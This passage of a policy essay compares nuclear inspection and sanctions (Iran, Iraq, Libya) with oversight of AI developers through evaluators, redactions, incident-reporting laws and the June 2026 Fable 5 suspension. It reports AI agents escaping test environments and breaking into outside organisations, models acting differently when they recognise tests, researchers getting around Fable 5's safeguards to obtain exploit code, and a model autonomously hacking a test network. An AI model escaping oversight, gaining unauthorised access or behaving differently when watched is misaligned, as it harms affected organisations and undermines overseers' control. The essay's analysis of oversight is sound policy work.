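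The agreement had given the United States benefits it could withhold from Iran. Years earlier, President George W. Bush had complained that "we've sanctioned ourselves out of influence with Iran," a remark Cortright and Lopez quote. Lifting sanctions in 2016 restored some of that influence, and Trump used all of it at once by reimposing them.

Iran stayed within the main limits for a year while European governments tried to save some of the trade it had been promised. It then broke the limits in stages. The times in the table are estimates by American officials, and the stockpile figures come from IAEA reports.

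| Date | Highest enrichment | Enriched uranium | Time to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb | What inspectors could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 | 3.67% | Under the limit of about 200 kg | At least a year | Nuclear plants, centrifuge workshops and uranium mines |
| February 2021 | 20% | 2,968 kg | Three or four months | The same, until 23 February |
| February 2023 | 60% | 3,761 kg, including 88 kg at 60% | About 12 days | Mainly declared nuclear plants |
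| June 2025, before the bombing | 60% | 9,875 kg, including 441 kg at 60% | About a week | Mainly declared nuclear plants |
| November 2025 | Not known | Not verified | Not known | Some undamaged sites |

Uranium enriched to 60 per cent is very close to weapons grade. Enriching 1,000 atoms of natural uranium to 60 per cent means removing about 988 of them, and going on to weapons grade, at 90 per cent, means removing only about four more. The IAEA counts about 42 kilograms of 60 per cent uranium as enough for one bomb if it is enriched further. By that measure, Iran had enough for about ten bombs in June 2025.

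Iran used inspection as leverage. In December 2020, days after an assassination that Iran blamed on Israel, its parliament passed a law to end the extra inspections unless Iran received sanctions relief. Iran stopped them in February 2021. In June 2022, after the IAEA's governing board criticised it, Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras. A supplier that withdraws benefits in stages can expect its partner to restrict access gradually as well.

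The IAEA could still measure the uranium at declared plants, but it lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. Inspectors could not rule out that Iran had set some up at a secret site, where a fairly small number would have been enough to finish enriching the 60 per cent stock.

It is harder to judge whether suspicion of Iran was false. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building a weapon. In June Israel attacked, and its prime minister said that Iran could have a bomb within months. The United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. Iran's uranium was real, unlike the nuclear programme that American analysts had believed existed in Iraq. The dispute was about what Iran meant to do with the uranium, which inspectors can't measure. But with fuller access they could at least have said whether Iran had a secret enrichment plant.

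The bombing damaged the plants and ended most of the remaining inspection. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July. In November 2025 the agency reported that it had been unable to verify the stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent for five months.

Defenders of the withdrawal point out that the agreement's main limits on enrichment would have expired by 2031, after which Iran could have legally built a large enrichment industry. They also note that Iran first enriched to 60 per cent in April 2021, when a new American president was offering to return to the agreement. Iran did so days after an explosion at its Natanz enrichment plant, which it blamed on Israel. The withdrawal therefore doesn't explain everything Iran did, but it left Iran about a week, rather than a year, from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb, while the agreement's limits still had several years to run.

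### What outsiders can see inside an AI developer

After inspectors left Yongbyon, satellites could still spot steam from the reactor. AI research leaves much less to see from outside. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that about half the new methods behind two major models took less computing power to develop than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. He knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. Checking that an idea works at full scale takes far more computing power, which is easier to notice.

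Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and writes about how governments could police a halt to advanced AI research. He lists 28 possible methods, including rewards for whistleblowers and AI systems that check a developer's code. Another is to station auditors inside companies, as the US nuclear regulator has done at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. He notes that members of the treaty against chemical weapons can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but that none ever has.

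METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, is the nearest thing AI has had so far to a resident inspector. It spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

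The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on METR's estimate and interviewed Anthropic employees about 15 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing used for training, and forecasts for a future model. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

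Inside access changed what could be concluded about Anthropic's progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see steady progress with a single jump, but that the scores of the unreleased models rule this out. METR's estimate is less firm than the headline suggests, however. One of its main measures, a combined benchmark score, gave a speed-up of 1.9 times for Anthropic but only 1.4 times when METR included every developer's models. METR says Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to the benchmarks.

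METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at a factor of less than 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

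The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny, but it mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

Outside reviewers also catch ordinary mistakes. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, from February, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a small staff survey as a "no". METR agreed that the model in question was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

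### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's November assessment. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR writes that it could share its broadest conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the removals were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether the conclusions depended on it.

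Companies had withheld less earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from exceptions marked in the text. The November assessment went deeper into how Anthropic trains its models, so it covered more information that the company had reason to withhold.

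Anthropic has a fair reason for withholding evidence that shows how to speed up AI research, since publishing it could make the danger worse. But the same information is commercially valuable, and a reader can't tell which concern led to a given deletion. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both reasons for keeping some information private. It presents evaluators as a substitute for publication, since they can see the evidence and tell the public what they conclude.

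The IAEA also keeps most of what its inspectors collect confidential, but its staff report to a board of governments that can demand explanations and refer a country to the UN Security Council. METR has no such body to report to. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full assessment, which would put the redacted evidence before people with the power to act on it.

### Tests of OpenAI's models

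The British government's AI Security Institute examines the narrower question of what a particular model can do. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a test in which three OpenAI models attacked a simulated company network. Security specialists had reviewed the network's design, and nobody had deliberately left a way in.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a test network on all 12 attempts without human help. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never broke in. The network had no defenders watching it, and a setup error gave the models a head start, so the result doesn't show that they could break into a well-guarded company's network. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest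 cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still told organisations to reassess their defences at once.

The researchers needed OpenAI's cooperation because they ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer can't do. If they lost that cooperation, they could still test the public versions, but those would refuse many of their requests. The researchers would have to guess whether a model that refused to break into a network could have done so. They might underestimate a dangerous model or overestimate the danger of a fairly harmless one.

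Testing a finished model also reveals little about what happens before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the worst failures may arise while a company is still using a model internally. It cites a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident began long before the final version of the model existed. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to be one of the evaluators that companies let inside, but the argument is plausible. The inspectors at Yongbyon had a similar blind spot for enrichment.

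### When evaluators lose access

There is no documented case of an AI developer shutting out an evaluator or regulator because a supplier had cut the developer off. Regulators have only recently gained the power to inspect AI developers and begun to question some of them about security incidents, so regulators have had little access to lose. Evaluators have lost access for other reasons, at least briefly.

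In the summer of 2026 Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity testing of its unreleased models after Claude models breached live systems. It resumed testing about a month later with stricter safeguards, according to The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026). Testing a model's hacking skills means letting it hack, so a mistake in the setup can turn the test into a real attack. Nuclear inspectors rarely face this problem, because tasks such as checking a seal can't set off a bomb.

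In late September the press reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would give the AI Security Institute its new models to test. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, describes this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. Less than ten weeks later the institute published its tests of two new OpenAI models, so any break with OpenAI was short. Those tests included no Anthropic models. No public evidence links either interruption to a missed danger or a false accusation, although a gap of a few weeks probably wouldn't leave such evidence.

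Companies also decide how much access to give outside evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September to give them the same access as employees. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but judges that the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise.

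METR has so far kept its access to Anthropic despite criticizing the company. In May it said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and by October Anthropic was giving METR's staff nearly the same access as an employee. Anthropic may have done this because it wanted to reassure investors and governments that autumn. A developer that had just lost its chips or its biggest customer might see less benefit in giving critics access. METR can already tell the public when Anthropic removes something from a report. It would help if evaluators could also announce when a developer reduces or ends their access, so the public doesn't have to rely on press reports, as it did in September.

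## Penalties, disclosure and a way back

Inspectors and evaluators see only part of what a partner is doing, so a supplier also depends on the partner to report its own dangerous work. If the supplier cuts off every partner it finds doing such work, whether the partner reported it or was caught, other partners who see this have a reason to hide their own work better.

Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, a much harsher measure than a cut-off, led both Iraq and Libya to hide their nuclear work better. *Sanctions with Inspectors* (Pauly, 2025), a chapter of a book on coercion, reports that Saddam Hussein told his scientists after the raid to avoid sensitive foreign help because it might alert intelligence agencies. Another chapter, *They Will Laugh at Us*, describes how Libya took note of the raid and kept its enrichment sites secret and mobile.

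### What silence costs

Regulators have the same problem with companies that spill chemicals or sell unsafe products. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when an offender will come forward. In their model, the authority examines people with probability p and imposes a penalty s on anyone it finds has done harm. Someone who reports the harm first pays r instead, and the authority does not examine them. An offender reports if

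r ≤ p × s.

Suppose a supplier has a 0.2 probability of finding a partner's hidden work, and the partner would lose 100 if cut off. The partner's expected loss from staying silent is then 20, so it will report the work only if it would lose less than 20 by reporting. If the supplier also cuts off partners who report, the loss from reporting, r, is 100, and no partner will report.

Kaplow and Shavell's main result is that a discount for reporting need not weaken deterrence. If r equals p × s, a partner that goes ahead expects to lose 20 whether it reports or not, so the same partners go ahead as before. But the supplier now learns about the work and doesn't have to investigate those who report. A partner that dislikes risk might accept a penalty slightly above 20 to avoid the uncertainty.

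The discount for self-reporting should shrink as evidence builds up. If the supplier already has a 90 per cent chance of proving the case, a partner that stays silent faces an expected penalty of 90 per cent of the full one, so it should be willing to report in return for any penalty below that. Persuading a partner to confess before anyone suspects it takes a much larger discount.

In the model the authority chooses p, the chance of discovery, but a real partner can lower it. Suppose the partner can halve p by spending 3 on a better hiding place. Silence then costs 13 (3 for the hiding place and 10 for the remaining risk), which is less than the 15 it costs to report, so the partner no longer reports. If the supplier doubles the penalty to 200, the same hiding place saves the partner 20 instead of 10. Harsher cut-offs therefore deter some partners and make the others hide more carefully.

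Kaplow and Shavell suggest several reasons why people stay silent in practice. The discount may be too small, or people may underestimate the risk of discovery. Some have good reason to think they won't be found out, and others don't realise they have done anything they should report. The model also assumes the authority keeps its word, which partners of the United States have often had reason to doubt.

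### Inspection that exposes a partner to attack

A partner may refuse inspection even if it has nothing to hide. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspectors who check for forbidden weapons also learn other things, such as where a base is weakly defended. The inspecting side could use this knowledge in a war or a coup. An agreement therefore needs enough inspection to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather attack than keep to the deal.

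Their model has one state that might arm and another that might inspect it. Let λ be the chance that a period of secret work produces the weapon, k the cost of the work, and G how much better off the state would be with the weapon than under punishment. Let S be what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which the inspecting state can use to reward compliance. If inspectors detect cheating with probability τ in each period, and leaving out the discounting of future gains, the state keeps its promise if

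[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

With the invented figures λ = 0.1, k = 1, G = 100 and S = 20, inspectors need at least a 39 per cent chance of catching cheating in each period. Suppose also that any inspection with more than a 30 per cent chance of catching it would reveal so much that the other side would prefer to attack. Then no level of inspection satisfies both governments. If inspections revealed nothing of military use, some level would always work, however tempting it was to cheat.

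Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several periods. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which they could count by spying, but not armies or air forces, which only inspectors could have checked. For the same reason, a ban on producing nuclear material should be easier to agree on than a ban on turning it into bombs, which might require inspectors to search many military bases.

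Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq blocked the most intrusive inspections in the 1990s because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam. Pauly, using recordings of Saddam's meetings, finds that Iraq was also afraid to confess. Its leaders tried to admit only what they thought the inspectors already knew, because new admissions might anger the United States and embarrass the governments that wanted to lift sanctions.

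In August 1995 Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, who had overseen the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan and began talking to UN inspectors. Iraq had to assume he would tell them everything, so it packed documents into boxes, hid them in a henhouse on Kamil's chicken farm, and hinted to inspectors that they should look there. The CIA concluded in 2004 that this had been a real attempt to disclose its past work while saving face. But at the time, the documents revealed more work on biological weapons than the UN had suspected and convinced outsiders that Iraq was very good at lying.

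In March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. By then Saddam had told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, the penalty for a violator that confesses (r) had risen to equal the penalty for one that is caught (s). Iraq had no reason to admit more because it would face the full penalty either way.

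AI developers face a milder version of this problem because they aren't under threat of military attack. But the records that would reassure an evaluator often also show how the company trains its models, which is why Anthropic redacted so much of METR's assessment. Coe and Vaynman expect the problem to ease when a partner keeps few other secrets in the places inspectors need to see. A developer could probably help by storing its records of safety incidents separately from those on its training methods.

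### Reporting AI incidents

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report them within 72 hours, and the state will be able to fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation. The act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine for a first violation would be less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

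These laws punish silence, which raises s. But a small fine adds little if a developer thinks discovery is unlikely. The California law also defines incidents narrowly. It counts losing control of a model as critical if this causes death or injury, so a developer may not have to report an agent that hacks another company without hurting anyone.

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents about the incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the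 companies monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

By early December the Commission was assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales. The law may not apply, however. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers incidents during testing, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

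The US Federal Trade Commission has been running its own investigation since the summer. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible breaches of consumer protection law, and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. There is no public evidence that the companies' disclosures prompted the investigation.

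Other developers could conclude that volunteering information leads to an investigation. But they have to weigh that risk against the cost of staying silent, which was high in this case because the agents had broken into other organisations' systems. If there was a 90 per cent chance that someone would trace the attacks, and silence then led to the maximum European fine, the expected fine for staying silent would have been 2.7 per cent of yearly sales.

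Developers have less incentive to report an incident that never leaves the company. If an agent tries to escape and fails, outsiders might have only a 5 per cent chance of finding out, so the expected cost of silence is 0.15 per cent of sales. The developer will report only if it expects almost no penalty for doing so. Regulators particularly need to hear about these near misses because they can still act before anyone is harmed.

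There is no good evidence yet that developers have become more or less open. Nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents go unreported, so a rise in reports could mean greater honesty, better detection or more incidents. Anthropic was still volunteering documents in the months after the US government suspended its newest models in June, which is mildly reassuring. But an incident with outside victims is a weak test of openness. A better test would be to compare what evaluators working inside a company find with what the company reports.

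### Whether forgiveness weakens deterrence

If a supplier forgives harm that a partner has disclosed, some partners may go ahead with dangerous work because they can confess later. We can use the model to see when this is a serious problem. Suppose there are 100 partners, whose gains from hidden work would be spread evenly between 0 and 100. The supplier finds such work with probability 0.2, and a partner that is cut off loses 100.

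| Cost of reporting | Partners who go ahead | Partners who report | Programmes the supplier never learns of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 0 | 64 |
| Just under 20 | About 80 | About 80 | 0 |
| 10 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

A discount that lowers a partner's loss from reporting to just under 20 barely affects deterrence. Lowering the loss to 10 leads ten more partners to go ahead, because their gains are between 10 and 20. The supplier might still choose 10 if partners are unsure how likely discovery is, since some would stay silent at 20.

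Whether the extra openness is worth ten more programmes depends on what the supplier can do once it knows about a programme. If every programme would cause the same harm, the lighter penalty for reporting reduces total harm as long as this knowledge lets the supplier prevent more than about 14 per cent of a programme's harm. That seems likely for a flaw in an AI model, which the developer can often fix, but less likely for a completed bomb or for model weights that anyone can already download.

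Forgiving everything is harder to defend, because if partners who report face no penalty, all 100 go ahead with the risky work. A supplier can avoid this by forgiving the concealment but still making the partner stop the work and pay for repairs.

A cut-off is harder to adjust than a fine, which a regulator can set at any amount. A supplier can still limit a cut-off by shortening it or stopping only some deliveries. This is one reason to make cut-offs reversible.

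### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government did this to Anthropic in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for defending computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon got around Fable's safeguards and had it identify several weaknesses in software. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the weakness. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June Anthropic received an order under export control law. The order required the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic.

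The government's order targeted one group of users, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including American defenders. Its other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and suggests that AI companies consider whether they need ways to check nationality.

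Anthropic complied with the directive but objected publicly the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. It considered the flaw narrow and warned that applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

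Over the next two weeks Anthropic and the government studied the Amazon report together. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same weaknesses. It also reports that every model the company tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

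Anthropic also made four commitments:

- It would give government testers earlier and wider access to important new models and their safeguards, with its own technical staff to help them.
- It would quickly tell the government about significant ways around its safeguards and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on misuse before publishing them.
- It would set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
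- It would work with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic was already doing some of this work with the government. It didn't explain in its statement what would happen if it broke a commitment.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as writing that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce.

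Neither Anthropic's statements nor Lutnick's post reports any measured effect on misuse. Fable had been available for only three days, so few attackers could have come to rely on it, and anyone who wanted the same help could have used another model. If Anthropic's tests are right, closing this flaw prevented very little harm. The suspension may have protected people from worse flaws that nobody had found, but it also took Mythos away from organisations that were using it to find and fix weaknesses.

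The government limited one substitute by asking OpenAI to offer its new GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Older models that could find the same weaknesses stayed on sale.

The clearest gain was in oversight. Anthropic promised to show the government more than before, whereas the United States lost sight of North Korea's plutonium programme when it cut off the country's oil. Anthropic had strong reasons to agree, since it wanted to sell its newest model and could turn the model back on within a day. Regaining a supplier's trust after years of broken promises would be much harder.

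Anthropic had not hidden the problem. It had warned at launch that people would probably find ways around the safeguards. The suspension is therefore better evidence about restoring access than about punishing concealment. It may even have discouraged openness. A researcher's report of a fairly minor flaw led to a worldwide shutdown, so the next company to find such a flaw may hesitate to write it down.

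Anthropic has proposed a remedy for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They would score each way around a model's safeguards on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to discover. A government that adopted the scale could announce in advance which scores would lead to a suspension. The flaw Amazon found would presumably have scored low, since other models could do the same thing.

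### Libya's disarmament

Libya took far longer to end its isolation. The United States imposed comprehensive sanctions in 1986, mainly over terrorism. The UN added its own in 1992 after Libyan agents bombed an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libyan officials later told interviewers that their government had tried to offer up its nuclear programme before the UN sanctions began, and that the cool American response convinced them they would gain nothing. Pauly thinks they were right, because Washington still wanted to remove Muammar Gaddafi.

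In 1998 the United States and Britain split their demands on Libya in two. Handing over two Lockerbie suspects for trial would get the UN sanctions lifted, but the American sanctions would remain until Libya dealt with its weapons. Libya handed over the suspects in April 1999, and the UN suspended its sanctions. Libya, the United States and Britain began secret talks the next month.

The threat of force grew after the attacks of September 2001, but Libya kept buying from the Khan network. By March 2003, Libya's oil output was half its 1970s peak. That month, just before the invasion of Iraq, Gaddafi's son Seif contacted British intelligence and offered to discuss the weapons. But Gaddafi feared a trap, and as late as September he angrily denied to American and British officers that he had any.

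In October 2003 American and British intelligence seized five containers of centrifuge equipment from the BBC China, a ship bound for Libya. Some American officials wanted to announce the seizure, but the two governments kept it secret and sent officers to show the Libyans what they knew. Seif Gaddafi later said this discretion had reassured his father that the two governments weren't looking for an excuse to attack.

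Within two weeks Libya let in a team of experts, but still claimed its nuclear work was peaceful. In November the Americans gave Libyan officials a recording of Khan discussing centrifuges with the head of their programme. During a second visit in December, Libya admitted that it had wanted nuclear weapons and handed over a warhead design. After American soldiers captured Saddam on 13 December, Gaddafi hesitated again, and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, phoned to reassure him. Libya announced on 19 December that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes.

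By September 2004 Libya had shipped out everything it had bought from Khan. The United States later lifted most of its sanctions and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

American leaders credited the invasion of Iraq with making Gaddafi give in. The invasion probably frightened him, but Libya had made its approach before the invasion began and kept importing equipment afterwards. Saddam's capture also made Gaddafi hesitate. *The Libyan Debate* (2017) notes that the Bush administration made no explicit threats and set no deadlines. Pauly argues that Gaddafi gave in only when he believed that complying would spare him. This fits the timing well, though Pauly relies heavily on memoirs and interviews, few American documents are available, and nobody knows what happened to many of Libya's records.

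Sanctions alone did not stop Libya's programme in the 17 years before the deal, but the United States could offer to lift them when Libya was ready to bargain. The deal also exposed much of Khan's network, which reduced the danger from other buyers.

### What a credible way back requires

A partner needs to know what it must do to regain its supply, and to believe that the supplier will then restore it. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of Pauly's book, recommends tying each demand to a penalty that the supplier can lift separately. A partner can then settle one dispute without settling the others, as in Libya. The book also describes research that found that attacks on civilians fall after the International Criminal Court indicts the leaders of armed groups, but return to their earlier level if the court doesn't lift the indictments.

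The supplier must also restrain others who might still punish the partner. The White House kept its own hardliners and Israel out of the Libyan talks for this reason. This will be difficult in AI because several authorities can act on the same facts. The Commerce Department could lift its controls on Anthropic, but it can't promise that the European Commission or the Federal Trade Commission won't use a later disclosure to seek a fine. A shared rule on how regulators treat voluntary reports would help.

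Telling the partner what the supplier already knows can make confession easier. Gaddafi and Saddam both admitted more once they thought their opponents knew the facts, because an admission would then do them little further harm. But a supplier that reveals its sources this way may not catch the next partner. The CIA warned its informants in Khan's network that seizing the BBC China would probably make Khan suspect a spy.

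Someone also has to check that the partner has stopped. Libya let experts see its equipment and then shipped it abroad. An AI developer can delete a model or end a training run, but it may keep copies, and its staff will remember the methods. The supplier would therefore need continuing access to check.

Offering a way back can also reward concealment. A partner may hide its work for as long as it can because, if the supplier finds out, it can confess and recover its supply. Suppose again that the probability of discovery is 0.2 and that a permanent cut-off would cause the partner a loss of 100. The supplier offers to restore supply to any partner that confesses after discovery, but only once that partner has suffered some loss.

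| Loss before supply returns | Average cost of staying silent beforehand | What the partner gains by complying after discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | 70 |
| 60 | 12 | 40 |
| 90 | 18 | 10 |

If the supplier restores supply after the partner has lost 30, a discovered partner has a strong reason to comply. But a partner that hides the work loses only 6 on average, so it will report early only if it would lose less than that by reporting. If the supplier demands a loss of 90, early reporting looks better, but a discovered partner gains little by complying and may carry on without the supplier.

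No single figure solves both problems. A supplier can reduce them by giving those who report early a very light penalty, perhaps a short pause while someone checks the work, and by restoring supply slowly to those caught hiding it. Better detection helps more, because it makes hiding work riskier without making it harder to regain supply. A cloud company could write such terms into its contracts, and the US government could add them to the chip licence conditions it set in January 2026.

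The promise also has to outlast the people who made it. In 2006 Britain and Libya signed a letter promising not to use force against each other, yet Britain joined the 2011 air campaign against Gaddafi, who was threatening to crush an uprising. According to the New York Times, nobody in the main White House debate about the campaign asked how it would look to countries that the United States wanted to disarm. President Obama later wrote that a few younger officials did warn that Iran might decide it needed a bomb, but that the discussion moved on.

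## Weighing the effects for a state and for an AI developer

A cut-off may leave a partner with less capability, but also angrier, harder to watch and more willing to sell what it has. A small model with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. Take expected harm to be

harm = capability × chance of misuse × chance that nobody catches the misuse in time.

Capability is 1 if the partner gets everything that continued supply would have given it. Suppose that while supply and inspection continue, the partner has a 20 per cent chance of misusing its capability, and outsiders would miss 40 per cent of misuse. Expected harm is then 1 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

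Suppose the supplier cuts the partner off. Capability falls by 40 per cent, the chance of misuse rises to 25 per cent, and the inspectors leave, so outsiders miss 80 per cent of misuse. Expected harm is 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.12, which is 50 per cent higher than before. The cut-off would have to reduce capability to 0.4 to keep expected harm at its earlier level.

The cut-off multiplies the partner's capability by 0.6, the chance of misuse by 1.25 and the chance of missing it by 2, so harm from the partner itself rises by a factor of 1.5. Most of the increase comes from losing the inspectors. Because this comparison depends only on proportions, a supplier can compare the two choices without knowing how likely misuse was to begin with, which it rarely knows.

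Deterrence can reverse the result. Suppose ten other governments or companies are considering similar work, and each would cause an expected harm of 0.2 if it went ahead, the figure the formula gives for a partner with full capability and no inspectors. If seeing the cutoff lowers each one's chance of starting by 0.02, it prevents 10 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.04 of expected harm. That exactly cancels the loss, and a larger drop would outweigh it.

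### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| What changes | Supply continues | After a cut-off | After a cut-off, with deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| The partner replaces most of what it lost (capability 0.9) | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| The partner replaces very little (capability 0.3) | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
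| The partner becomes no more willing to misuse the capability | 0.08 | 0.096 | 0.056 |
| Inspectors stay after the cut-off | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Inspectors were missing 60 per cent of misuse all along | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| The partner may sell to one buyer | 0.09 | 0.144 | 0.104 |
| The example lowers others' chance of starting by only 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The supplier has just learned that inspection missed the hidden work, so it should take the row about weak inspectors seriously. If inspectors had been missing more than 60 per cent of misuse, the cut-off would reduce harm even if it deterred no one.

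The row on onward transfer assumes that the chance of a sale rises from 5 to 20 per cent after a cut-off, and that a buyer who got the full capability would cause an expected harm of 0.2. If the partner has only 60 per cent of the capability to sell, the buyer gets 60 per cent of it.

Open release changes the result because so many people receive the model. Suppose the people who download a model at full capability would together cause an expected harm of 1, and the developer has a 50 per cent chance of publishing it whether or not the supplier cuts it off. Total harm is then 0.58 with continued supply and 0.42 after a cut-off. The cut-off helps here because it makes the model the developer might publish weaker. But if the developer would publish only if it were cut off, the cut-off raises total harm from 0.08 to 0.72.

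The model wrongly treats the three quantities as independent. A partner that knows nobody is watching may become more willing to misuse what it has. If so, losing the inspectors does more harm than the model shows.

### How long the danger lasts

A cut-off usually delays a capability rather than permanently shrinking it. A capability of 0.6 could mean that the partner has the full capability for only the last six years of a ten-year period. Given the other figures, the delay is worthwhile only if it covers at least 60 per cent of the dangerous period. A four-year delay is enough if the danger lasts six years, but not if it lasts 20.

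The danger from a nuclear weapon can last as long as the state that has it, but the danger from a particular AI ability may be much shorter. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During that time, defenders know roughly what is coming and can prepare. She suggests they could overhaul the security of power grids, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment.

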